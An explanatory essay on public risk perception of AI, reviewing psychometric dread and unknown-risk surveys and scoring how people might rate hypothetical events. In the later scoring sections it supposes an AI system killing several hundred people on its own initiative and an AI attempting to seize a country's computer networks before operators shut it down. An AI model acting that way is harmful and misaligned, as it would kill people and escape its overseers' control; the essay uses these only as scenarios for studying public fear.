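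Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has tried to explain how such a link could arise. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* (Kahan, 2008) adds psychological mechanisms to the theory. He acknowledges that this conflicts with part of Douglas and Wildavsky's own view. He argues that people with different values accept and dismiss evidence in ways that protect what they already believe, and that they give more credit to experts who seem to share their values.

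Kahan's group tested this with nanotechnology, about which few people had firm opinions. They gave the same information to people who tend to doubt environmental risks and to people who tend to believe in them. The doubters were more likely to conclude that the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh its risks, and the believers were more likely to conclude the opposite. This is better evidence than a correlation between worldviews and fears, because the experimenters controlled what people read. It suggests that more information about an unfamiliar technology can make people disagree more. The psychometric map can't show that disagreement because it plots each hazard as a single point.

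Trust is a more direct explanation. Most people can't check whether a reactor or a chemical plant is safe, so it would make sense for them to judge the risk by how much they trust the people in charge. Slovic and his colleagues James Flynn and Mark Layman suggested around 1990 that trust was an important missing factor. In 1999, the Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist reported a strong relationship between trust and perceived risk.

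Sjöberg doubts that trust and perceived risk are so strongly related. In his 2002 paper, he reports that most studies have found that trust explains about 10 percent of the variance in perceived risk. He thinks Siegrist found a stronger relationship because Siegrist measured both by asking people how far they agreed with similar statements, so a person's general tendency to agree or disagree would affect both scores. Most other researchers had asked for separate ratings. Sjöberg says a later study of his own confirmed this explanation.

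It is also unclear which kind of trust matters. In a study of four western European countries, Mattias Viklund found that general trust in other people was a better predictor of how much someone feared a risk than trust in those responsible for it. After two small Swedish communities voted against further studies for a nuclear waste repository, interviewers found people who opposed the repository even though they didn't really distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities.

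Sjöberg thinks people can trust experts to be honest and competent while doubting that science knows enough. He calls trust in the science itself epistemic trust, and in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argues that it matters much more than trust in organisations. If he is right, an AI company could convince the public of its good intentions and still fail to reassure people, because they might think nobody understands the systems well enough. However, much of the evidence for this is Sjöberg's own, and it comes largely from Sweden and from nuclear issues.

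His other candidate is a sense that a technology tampers with nature. The nine standard scales don't measure whether people see a hazard as unnatural or immoral. Sjöberg (2000) reports in *Factors in Risk Perception* that adding such a factor considerably improves the psychometric model, and elsewhere that in some data it accounts for what dread would otherwise explain. The factor may be a useful addition, but most of the disagreement between people remains unexplained even with it. Willis and colleagues describe two of his studies that included it, one on nuclear waste and one on an accident like Chernobyl, in which all the factors together explained 28 and 20 percent of the differences in perceived risk.

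None of these theories has replaced the map. They mostly explain a little more of why individuals differ, and like the dread scores they rest largely on correlations, which don't show what causes what. Distrust of a company may make people fear its technology, but the fear could also come first and cause the distrust. Sjöberg raises the same problem about dread, which he thinks is probably a result of perceived risk rather than its cause.

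### What the map can be used for

The map is most reliable for comparing how risky a population, on average, considers different hazards. The Basel figures are the best evidence for this because they cover a very broad list and include hazards that weren't used to fit the formula. If researchers surveyed the public after an AI attack, average ratings on the nine scales should give a good estimate of whether people saw it as riskier than a chemical spill, for example.

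Average ratings can still mislead when the public is divided. An average dread rating of 4 could mean that everyone feels moderately uneasy, or that half the population is terrified and the other half unconcerned, and the two would lead to very different politics. Even for the 30 familiar hazards in 2013, people agreed only moderately about which were riskiest, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.37. Any survey on an AI attack should report the spread of answers as well as the averages.

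The map predicts one person's views less well than a group's average. Willis and colleagues used the averaged factors to predict how each of their 30 participants judged ecological risk. The factors explained 93 percent of the variance in the group's average judgments but only 46 percent for a typical individual. For 22 of the 30 people, hazards with greater ecological impact on the averaged map seemed significantly riskier, though how closely people followed this pattern varied a great deal. Predicting which person will be more afraid of a particular hazard is harder still.

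The usual questionnaire also doesn't specify whose risk people should judge. Sjöberg found that people then seem to rate the risk to others, which they often consider larger than the risk to themselves. But for technologies people feel they have little control over, demand for government action depends more on their perceived personal risk. The two ratings are usually close for technologies, but information technology was an exception. In a 1999 survey of a representative sample of Swedes, people saw its risks as mainly a problem for others, apparently because they thought they could protect themselves. A survey that asked only about the risk of AI in general might therefore overestimate how strongly people wanted protection.

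The map has the least support as a way to predict change over time. Between 1978 and 2013, nuclear power fell from an extreme position on the unknown axis to tenth of the 30 hazards. Commercial aviation moved down on dread, while vaccinations and school and college football moved up on both axes. A researcher in 1978 could not have used the map to predict which way any of these hazards would move. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest plausible reasons, such as fewer air accidents and more attention to head injuries, but they came up with them after seeing the changes. They attribute a small fall in nuclear power's catastrophe rating to the time that had passed since Chernobyl, even though the Fukushima accident had happened only two years before their survey.

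Public demand for safety can change even when dread does not. The average dread rating for the 30 hazards was 2.85 in 1978 and 2.84 in 2013, yet the share of judgments in which people wanted a hazard made safer fell from half to about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the two samples differed and many of the hazards had become safer in the meantime. Still, it is a good reason not to use a high dread score from the weeks after an attack to predict what people will want years later.

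## How do people rate AI today?

Pollsters often ask about AI, but few researchers have had people rate it on psychometric scales. The Basel Risk Norms include artificial intelligence, but Hussain and colleagues do not report its ratings separately in their article. They also finished collecting answers in October 2022, just before ChatGPT launched. Those ratings would be a poor guide to how people see AI now, because American opinion shifted soon afterwards. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. The share has hardly changed since, and was 52 percent again in June 2026.

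### Generative AI on the two axes

The most useful recent data come from *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT. Participants gave each of seven digital hazards an overall risk rating from 1 to 7, then rated it on nine scales close to the standard ones. The dread score is the plain average of five of these scales, and the unknown score is the average of the other four.

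| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had the highest unknown score, almost a full point above the next hazard. It ranked fourth of seven on dread, and people rated only internet browsing as less risky overall.

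Generative AI's risk rating was probably low partly because participants were comparing it with crimes. Malware, phishing and the two kinds of theft are harmful by definition, but the questionnaire described generative AI as technology that creates texts, images and videos, with ChatGPT and Copilot as examples, and didn't mention any harm.

Carbone and colleagues place generative AI in the high-dread part of their map, but its score of 4.39 is only a little above the middle of the scale, and all seven hazards fall within one point of each other. Because the list doesn't include nuclear power or bicycles, we can't tell whether 4.39 would count as high on the older maps. The researchers also replaced the standard question about killing many people at once with one about whether few or many people are exposed. This hardly matters for a chatbot, but for an AI attack it would remove one of the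 ratings most likely to raise the dread score.

The study may help explain why some people find generative AI riskier than others do. Across the 300 participants, its overall risk rating correlated at 0.47 with dread and at −0.05 with unknown risk. Dread therefore accounts for about 22 percent of the variation in individuals' risk ratings, and unfamiliarity for almost none. Earlier studies needed nine characteristics to explain about as much of the variation for a single hazard. Participants agreed that generative AI was new and poorly understood, but those who thought so most strongly did not tend to rate it as riskier.

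Expertise didn't make AI feel familiar either. Carbone and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by their ratings. The group with the highest self-rated expertise, 78 percent of whom worked in IT, gave AI an "unknown" score of 4.07 and no other hazard more than 2.93. The groups overlap a good deal, so the boundaries between them aren't very reliable, but AI had the highest "unknown" score in all four.

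### Weighing risk against benefit

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population. The survey used 71 short statements about what AI might do or become within ten years, from making medical diagnoses to destroying humanity. Each person judged 15 randomly chosen statements, so about 230 people judged each one. They rated how likely the statement was to come true, how risky it was for them, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

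The overall judgment followed the risk and benefit ratings very closely:

overall judgment ≈ 0.710 × benefit − 0.504 × risk

Across the 71 statements, the benefit and risk ratings explained 96.4 percent of the variance in the overall judgment. For self-driving cars, the average benefit rating of 22.3 adds 15.8 points to the predicted judgment and the average risk rating of 36.1 subtracts 18.2, which gives a prediction of −2.4. The actual average was +3.6.

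In Brauner and colleagues' study, the average overall judgment of AI was negative, at −19.7, mainly because of perceived risk. The average risk rating was 34.7, which lowered the overall judgment by about 17 points. The average benefit rating was nearly neutral, at −5.2, and lowered it by only about 4. The researchers conclude that benefits shape people's feelings about AI more than risks do, but this is true only in the sense that a one-point change in the benefit rating affected the overall judgment more than a one-point change in the risk rating.

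The 96.4 percent also comes from averages, so it has the weakness that Sjöberg complained about. When Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's own answers instead, the overall judgment still correlated more strongly with benefit (0.87) than with risk (about −0.7). It isn't clear how much people weigh risks against benefits, though. Someone who dislikes an idea may mark it as risky, useless and bad in one quick reaction, and the researchers accept that their short questions capture snap judgments.

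The weights people give to benefit and risk may differ between countries. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, put the same statements to 60 people in China and 52 in Germany. The Chinese participants were more optimistic and weighted benefit and risk almost equally (0.484 and −0.463), while the Germans gave benefit about twice the weight of risk (0.715 and −0.337). These were small convenience samples, so the results are only suggestive.

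### Why "AI" is not one hazard

The average risk ratings in the large German survey ranged from −22.5, for AI being humorous, to 68.4, for criminals misusing it. A person who rates "AI" as a single hazard has to choose which of these things to think about, and two people may choose very differently. The statements below come closest to five things people might have in mind: everyday chatbots, self-driving cars, job loss, AI misuse and AI acting on its own.

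| In ten years' time | Likely | Risky | Useful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps me with my tasks | 39.4 | 2.3 | 29.4 | 17.6 |
| AI drives cars independently | 68.9 | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 48.7 | −13.6 | −33.5 |
| AI threatens my professional future | −17.8 | 15.1 | −20.0 | −27.7 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
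| AI destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |

**Everyday chatbots.** Germans saw almost no risk in an AI helper, and Italians rated generative AI as much less risky than phishing. In the United States, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65 percent of adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in the past week. Most people described their own use in generally positive terms, but 69 percent of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, and 39 percent of users felt they were becoming too dependent on it for answers.

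Germans considered self-driving cars the most likely of all 71 developments. They rated the risk close to the average for the list but also saw a clear benefit, and judged the cars slightly positive overall. Trust in AI may matter more here than general worry about it. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) compared groups of Americans with different views of AI and found that each group's opinion on whether AI drives better than people depended on how much it trusted AI, rather than on how concerned it was.

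**Job loss.** Germans rated the destruction of many jobs at 48.7 for risk and the threat to their own careers at only 15.1. Part of the gap is due to retirement, since more than a fifth of the participants had retired. The gap also resembles Sjöberg's finding that people in Sweden saw the risks of information technology as mainly a problem for others. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) found that 49.2 percent of people in the United States were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce.

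**AI misuse.** People rated criminal misuse the riskiest of all 71 statements, judged it the most negatively overall, and thought it very likely. Americans, too, worry more about the people using AI than about AI itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so.

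**AI acting on its own.** Germans gave the loss of human control a risk rating of 57.2, which is high but below criminal misuse. They rated AI destroying humanity at only 42.3, lower than job losses and far lower than AI administering justice (64.6). They may have rated it low because they didn't expect it to happen, but likelihood and risk were almost unrelated across the 71 statements, so that explanation is uncertain. A simple question about "risk" doesn't seem to measure how terrible people think an outcome would be.

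None of these studies includes ratings of an AI attack on the nine standard scales. Carbone and colleagues used most of those scales, but they asked about tools such as ChatGPT. Brauner and colleagues asked about AI escaping human control, but not whether people dread it, whether a careful person could stay safe, or whether it would kill many people at once. Their statement also describes a general condition rather than an event with victims. Combining the two studies wouldn't fill the gap, because they share no hazards or scales. Anyone estimating where an AI attack falls on the map therefore has to reason from hazards that people have rated.

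### Present harms and extinction

People generally worry more about harms that AI is already causing than about human extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether talk of extinction changes this. The 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms to society, or about its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms. The headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

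The public could still react strongly to an AI attack. Reading a headline about a possible disaster is a much weaker experience than living through a real one. Once it had happened, an attack that society survived would also be a present harm, with victims and damage, rather than an extinction risk. People in these experiments worried most about present harms.

Chapman University's 2026 edition of its annual survey of Americans' fears also shows people worrying mainly about harm to society's institutions. According to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), AI entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process ranked third, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25.

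Of the 1,221 adults who answered the survey in April 2026, 51.9 percent feared AI's effect on politics, 51.8 percent feared a loved one becoming seriously ill, and 49.7 percent feared AI's effect on the economy. These figures come from a Japanese account of the survey, カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, concludes that people fear AI more than a terminal diagnosis for someone they love. But the figure for illness is only 0.1 points below the one for AI and politics, and it is 2.1 points above the one for AI and the economy. Both differences are smaller than the margin of error, which is nearly 3 points.

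AI also reached the top ten partly because several other fears declined. In 2025 the tenth fear on Chapman University's list was at 52.7 percent, so 51.9 percent would not have been enough. In 2026 the tenth was at 47.3 percent, and the previous year's figure for AI replacing workers would have easily made the list. The two AI fears that made the top ten may also not have been on the earlier questionnaire, since the 2025 list has only one entry under artificial intelligence, the one about jobs. The survey is good evidence that about half of Americans are afraid of what AI might do to their institutions, but weaker evidence that their fear suddenly grew.

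### Who is more afraid?

Rafe and colleagues looked directly for divisions within the public. They took nine questions about AI from a Pew survey of 5,255 American adults in August 2024 and used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They found four groups:

| Group | Share of adults | Typical view of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | The highest level of concern |
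| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned, and mostly distrustful of AI for important decisions |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned, often unsure |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Scattered answers, with the most trust and excitement |

More than 70 percent of Americans belonged to the two most concerned groups, and only about a tenth belonged to the one group with much enthusiasm. The Pew data are over two years old, but the overall balance of concern and excitement has barely changed since then.

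The name "Extreme Alarm" is slightly misleading here. The survey covered six concerns about AI, which were bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, reduced human connection and job loss. It included no questions about physical destruction or loss of control. The group's members were alarmed about ordinary harms, and they might or might not be the people most frightened by an AI attack.

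More alarmed groups also considered speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers bigger problems in their communities. Rafe and colleagues see this as support for cultural theory, but it could also be that some people worry more about everything or tend to choose the strongest answer on any questionnaire.

Demographic groups differ slightly in how they view AI. Reviewing earlier research, Rafe and colleagues report that older people, women, people with less formal education and political conservatives tend to be more concerned about it. In Germany, Brauner and colleagues found that older people saw more risk (a correlation of 0.197), but found no significant difference between men and women. People who felt more capable of understanding and using AI saw somewhat less risk. Age, gender and two measures of readiness for technology together explained only 5.9 percent of the differences in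 perceived risk between individuals.

The political pattern in the United States has changed since the older studies. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap between the parties, with 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Such a large shift among liberals in three years suggests that the politics of AI are not settled enough to predict which side would be more frightened after an attack.

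People who use AI also tend to fear it less. In the 2026 Chapman survey, 46 percent of those who used AI at least once a week feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. A meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues, summarised in the large German survey, also found that familiarity and trust went with lower perceived risk from AI built for specific tasks. Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman, therefore thinks fear may decline as more people use AI. But the Chapman researchers cannot tell whether using AI reassures people or less fearful people are quicker to use it.

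Comparisons between countries show the opposite pattern. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more fearful about the future. Both findings can be true, and inferring one from the other would be the ecological fallacy. Still, they make it risky to assume that a country will grow calmer about AI as its people use it more. In the United States, weekly use rose from 52 percent of adults in early 2025 to 65 percent in May 2026, according to Rainie and Anderson, while the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half.

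## Would a destructive AI attack score as an extreme dread risk?

An AI attack that killed many people would probably score about as high on dread as nuclear power. If people used AI to kill the same number, the score would probably be almost as high. The score for a failed AI takeover with few deaths is harder to estimate, because it would depend on whether people judged the takeover by the harm it did or by the harm it could have done. These estimates are based on ratings of similar hazards where those exist and on guesses elsewhere.

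### Scoring three events

The events are:

- an AI attack, in which an AI system kills several hundred people on its own initiative
- AI misuse, in which people use an AI system to kill several hundred
- a failed takeover, in which an AI system tries to seize control of a country's computer networks and does serious damage, but its operators shut it down and few people die.

Suppose that after each event, researchers asked the public to rate the risk of more events like it on the nine scales. The table shows estimates of the average answers, to the nearest half point. "Data" means people have rated AI itself on similar scales, "analogue" means the number comes from a similar hazard, and "judgment" means it is a guess. The last row applies the 2013 formula, with the same means, standard deviations and loadings that gave nuclear power a dread score of 2.9.

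| Characteristic | AI attack, many deaths | AI misuse, many deaths | Failed takeover, few deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness (7 = involuntary) | 5, analogue | 5, analogue | 5, analogue |
| Immediacy (7 = delayed) | 2, judgment | 2, judgment | 3, judgment |
| Known to those exposed (7 = not known) | 4.5, data | 4.5, data | 4.5, data |
| Known to science (7 = not known) | 4.5, data | 4.5, data | 4.5, data |
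| Control (7 = controllable) | 2, analogue | 2.5, analogue | 2.5, judgment |
| Newness (7 = old) | 2, judgment | 3, judgment | 2, judgment |
| Catastrophe (7 = catastrophic) | 6, analogue | 6, analogue | 4, judgment |
| Dread (7 = gut-level dread) | 5.5, judgment | 5.5, judgment | 4.5, judgment |
| Severity (7 = certain to be fatal) | 5.5, analogue | 5.5, analogue | 3.5, judgment |
| **Dread score** | **3.1** | **2.8** | **1.7** |

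Most of the analogues are nuclear power's 2013 ratings for voluntariness, control, catastrophe and severity, rounded to the nearest half point. An AI attack would resemble a reactor accident in these respects, since its victims would not have chosen the risk and could have done little to save themselves. The control rating for misuse is slightly higher, near commercial aviation's 2.68, because people may feel they can avoid the places human attackers target.

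The entries marked "data" come from the Italian survey in which generative AI averaged 4.50 on the scales for unknown risk. They are weaker evidence than the label suggests, because the participants were rating chatbots and 4.50 is an average of four scales. This has little effect on the dread score, since the two knowledge ratings together lower it by only about 0.2.

The guesses for gut-level dread matter more. The guess of 5.5 for both the AI attack and the misuse is slightly above nuclear power's 5.28, the highest average on the 2013 list. The guess of 4.5 for the failed takeover is close to the figure for surgery.

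A reasonable cut-off for an extreme dread score is 2.5, a little below nuclear power's score, though there is no official one. By that standard, the AI attack and the misuse are extreme, but the failed takeover is not.

The first two scores are close to nuclear power's partly because they use nuclear power's ratings, so the calculation can't confirm that people would see an AI attack as they see nuclear power. It is more useful for estimating how wrong the comparison would have to be to change the conclusion. A one-point change in the rating for gut-level dread or control changes the score by about 0.3. The effect is about 0.2 for catastrophe, severity or voluntariness, and about 0.1 for newness.

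### Nuclear war, nerve gas and terrorism

The map of 81 hazards is better than the 2013 list for comparing an AI attack with the worst hazards people can imagine, because the list contains mostly ordinary activities. Slovic and Weber (2002) reprint the map in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* and point out that nuclear weapons and nuclear power score highest on the characteristics that make up dread. Reactor accidents, nuclear war and nerve gas accidents are all on the high-dread side of the map.

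These hazards differ on the unknown axis. People see the harm from a reactor accident as invisible, delayed and poorly understood, but nuclear war and nerve gas as easier to understand. An AI attack would probably be closer to reactor accidents, because people already consider AI new and poorly understood. An attack by people misusing AI might score somewhat lower, since human violence is familiar even when the weapon is new.

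The larger map also includes characteristics that the nine scales leave out, such as danger to future generations, on which AI may score high. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 survey in which 65 percent of American adults thought AI might harm future generations, while 51 percent thought it might harm them personally. By 2023, 48 percent agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that a threat to future generations raised dread more than anything else they tested, so the nine scales may understate the dread an AI attack would cause.

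Even so, an attack that killed several hundred people would probably score below nuclear war. It could come close if people saw it as the start of something much larger, but no ratings exist from which to estimate how many would.

Terrorism ought to be the best guide to AI misuse, and perhaps to an AI attack, because it involves someone trying to cause harm. Slovic and Weber wrote that the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters that followed "would most certainly fall in the extreme upper-right quadrant" of the map, where dread and unknown risk are both high. But this was an expert judgment, and they said they knew of no recent studies in which people had rated those attacks.

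*A Multi-Method, Multi-Hazard Approach to Explore the Uniqueness of Terrorism Risk Perceptions* (Lee, Lemyre and Krewski, 2010) analysed telephone interviews with 1,503 Canadians from the winter of 2004 about terrorism, motor vehicles, climate change, mobile phones and recreational exercise. Respondents saw terrorism as less controllable and more uncertain than the other hazards, as Slovic and Weber would expect, but they also saw it as less of a threat.

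The wording of the questions explains part of this. For the threat question, respondents rated how far each hazard was a risk "to your personal health". A Canadian in 2004 could reasonably think that terrorism was horrifying but very unlikely to hurt them, especially as Canada had not been the target of the 2001 attacks. Terrorism could still score high on dread because the catastrophe and severity scales measured how bad the harm would be. Only about one in eight of the eligible people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it seems that a hazard can score as a dread risk without making people in a distant country feel threatened.

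In the Canadian data, people who felt more control over terrorism worried slightly more about it, although Lee and colleagues had expected them to worry less. Perhaps worried people take precautions and then feel more in control, though a single survey can't show this. A low average control rating may still help identify a dreaded hazard without explaining which people will worry about it.

People can see a hazard, such as climate change, as a large-scale threat even when no hostile agent is behind it. In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,203 Americans in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. They randomly assigned each person to answer questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. People saw both as very threatening, unfairly distributed and hard to control, and rated the virus as slightly more dreadful. An AI attack could therefore get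 most of its dread score from mass death and helplessness, even if people regarded the system as a machine with no intentions.

### What does a hostile agent add?

Slovic and Weber distinguish terrorism from floods and industrial accidents because terrorists can search for weaknesses that nobody has checked. Engineers can treat even a complicated reactor failure as a matter of probability, because its causes don't change in response to the precautions. Terrorism involves "an intelligent and motivated opponent", which makes it a problem for game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

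In *Terrorism as Hazard*, Slovic (2002) called terrorism "a new species of trouble" because the hazard comes from the terrorists' own thinking, and models of that thinking are too crude to predict where, when and how they will strike next. He therefore considered vulnerability analysis appropriate. This analysis looks for the places where a society could suffer serious harm, even when nobody can say how likely an attack on them is.

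An opponent who adapts could raise several ratings at once. If guards protect airports, attackers can choose railway stations, so the risk seems harder to reduce and harder for any individual to avoid. Past safety also reassures people less, because ten years without an attack could mean that an opponent is still preparing one, whereas ten years without a reactor accident are some evidence that reactors are safe. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) makes the related point that terrorism offers no natural moment to sound the "all clear".

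An AI system that could plan would create the same difficulties, and possibly others. People have long experience of why other people turn violent, but they might find it much harder to guess what an AI system wanted, or whether it could want anything. If they also thought that copies of the system could still be running, shutting down the original would not be enough to reassure them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that terrorism frightens people more than other disasters do. *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights* (Slovic, 2016) includes a pilot study that used invented news reports about a theme park. The reports varied in whether they described terrorism, and in the mechanism (an explosion or an infectious disease), the victims (tourists or government officials), the motive, and the number of deaths (0, 15 or 495). In one version, a suicide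 bomber killed at least 495 tourists. In another, terrorists released anthrax near a group of officials, and nobody had died 16 days later.

People who read about terrorism felt more at risk and less able to protect themselves. They also worried more about their safety during the day and felt a greater need to avoid public places and leave the area. On all of these measures, people reacted more strongly to a terrorist scenario involving anthrax than to one involving a bomb. This may be relevant to AI because people can't easily tell whether an AI system has compromised the networks around them, just as they can't see anthrax spores.

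These results support a higher control-related score for deliberate attacks, meaning that people feel less control over them. But they don't isolate the effect of intention, because the word "terrorism" also implies an organised group that has political aims and may attack again. An AI attack might carry the same risk of being repeated but involve no organised group or political aims.

### Does it matter if the AI seems to have a mind?

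Pauketat and colleagues tested whether people find AI more threatening when it acts on its own or has feelings. They invented an assistant called Corion, which does calculations and looks up information, and described it differently to different people. The project included four experiments with 2,702 American adults.

In the experiment on autonomy, 254 people read one of two descriptions of Corion. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals. When a breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on and decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. The other Corion stayed off until somebody turned it on. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be, including to future generations.

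The autonomous description raised average perceived harm by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. This is a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. In a separate experiment with 256 people, describing Corion as able to feel raised perceived harm by a similar amount, 0.32 standard deviations. When Pauketat and colleagues combined all four experiments, autonomy increased perceived threat more than sentience did, and the effect of sentience was inconsistent.

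People also seem to infer feelings from autonomy, and autonomy from feelings. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who read that Corion was autonomous rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher, and those who read that it could feel rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. After an AI attack, many people might therefore conclude that the system had feelings or malice, even if investigators had found only that nobody ordered it to act.

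If autonomy added half a point to the gut-level dread rating of an AI attack, the dread score would rise by only 0.15, far less than many deaths and lack of control would add. But half a point is probably too low for a real attack, because Corion made only harmless decisions, such as reading about the weather, and the participants were rating AI as a whole. A system that had decided to kill people would be a much more frightening example of autonomy, though no experiment has measured how much more.

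### Would people fear the AI or its users?

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents. Another 2 percent volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12 percent gave no opinion. At first sight, this suggests that human misuse of AI should have a higher dread score than an attack by an AI.

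The question doesn't measure dread, though, because people have to choose between two worries without rating how strong either one is. Someone terrified of both could give the same answer as someone barely concerned about either. In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so many of those who chose human users must also have been concerned about AI itself.

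People may also have been judging which danger was more likely. Criminals have always used new technology, and Brauner and colleagues found that Germans considered criminal misuse of AI much more likely than a loss of human control. An actual AI attack would narrow that gap, because people could no longer dismiss the idea as science fiction. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, but warnings affect people much less than an attack with victims would.

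The poll is still a good reason not to assume that people would find an autonomous machine more dreadful than a human killer, so the table gives both events the same gut-level dread rating. If the poll instead reflects a real difference, with misuse rated 6 and the AI attack rated 5, both events would have a dread score of 3.0. The AI attack would seem newer and harder for the public to avoid, which would offset its lower rating.

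### What could lower the score?

People choose to use AI every day, an important difference from nuclear power. If an attack came through a personal assistant the victims had installed, other people might see the risk as partly voluntary and think they could avoid it by being more careful. But changing how they used AI would not protect them from an attack that came through a water system or a power grid.

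Daily users may also feel safer than they are. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic and colleagues describe research in which most people thought they were better drivers than average and less likely than average to be harmed by the products they used. Each uneventful trip seems to confirm a driver's skill. Millions of uneventful conversations with a chatbot could give its users the same confidence, which would raise the control rating and lower dread.

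Clear benefits may help too, but only indirectly, because none of the nine scales measures benefits. Slovic and colleagues found that opponents of nuclear power saw little to lose by giving it up. Many considered it a supplement to other energy sources that were already adequate or could become so through conservation. Someone whose job or medical care depends on AI would find it harder to think of AI that way. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found that people who saw a large benefit in an activity tended to see less risk in it.

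The dread score of an AI attack is different from the dread score of AI, so people's use of AI and the benefits they get from it could protect the reputation of everyday AI without making an attack any less frightening. Just as people dread nuclear power but not X-rays, they might calmly keep using chatbots while dreading the kind of system that carried out the attack. It would be harder for them to separate the two if the attacker were the same model they used at work.

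People's beliefs about the cause of the attack could make a larger difference. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to judge how similar 18 hazards were, without telling them which characteristics to consider. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although it was rated very differently from them on the usual risk characteristics. The hazards formed groups that included violent acts, technological disasters and diseases.

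Johnson and Tversky suggested that people use such similarities to decide how to respond to something new. After someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, fear seemed to spread to other nonprescription medicines but not to foods, although many foods were just as easy to tamper with. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the category people put a threat in can matter more than its technical details.

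People could put an AI attack in several categories. If the system's messages showed that it had planned the deaths, people would probably compare the attack with violent acts. If the system killed people by giving wrong instructions to hospital equipment, the event might look like a software fault, and people would compare it with a plane crash or a faulty medical device. An attack by people misusing AI might look like an ordinary murder with an unusual weapon, particularly if police quickly arrested those responsible. The investigation might take months, and the public might first put the attack in the wrong category.

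### Changing the least certain ratings

The table below shows which changes to the uncertain ratings would change the verdict. Each row starts from the original estimates, and a score of 2.5 or more still counts as extreme.

| What people conclude | Ratings that change | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI attack** | | | |
| The victims had chosen to use the product | Voluntariness 5 → 3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
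| AI is no longer new | Newness 2 → 4 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| The risk is bad, but less dreadful than nuclear power | Dread 5.5 → 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Careful people can stay safe | Control 2 → 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| All four of the above | As above | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| It kills people one at a time, over months | Catastrophe 6 → 3, immediacy 2 → 4 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| **AI misuse** | | | |
| It was an ordinary crime | Control 2.5 → 3.5, newness 3 → 4.5, dread 5.5 → 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
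| **Failed takeover** | | | |
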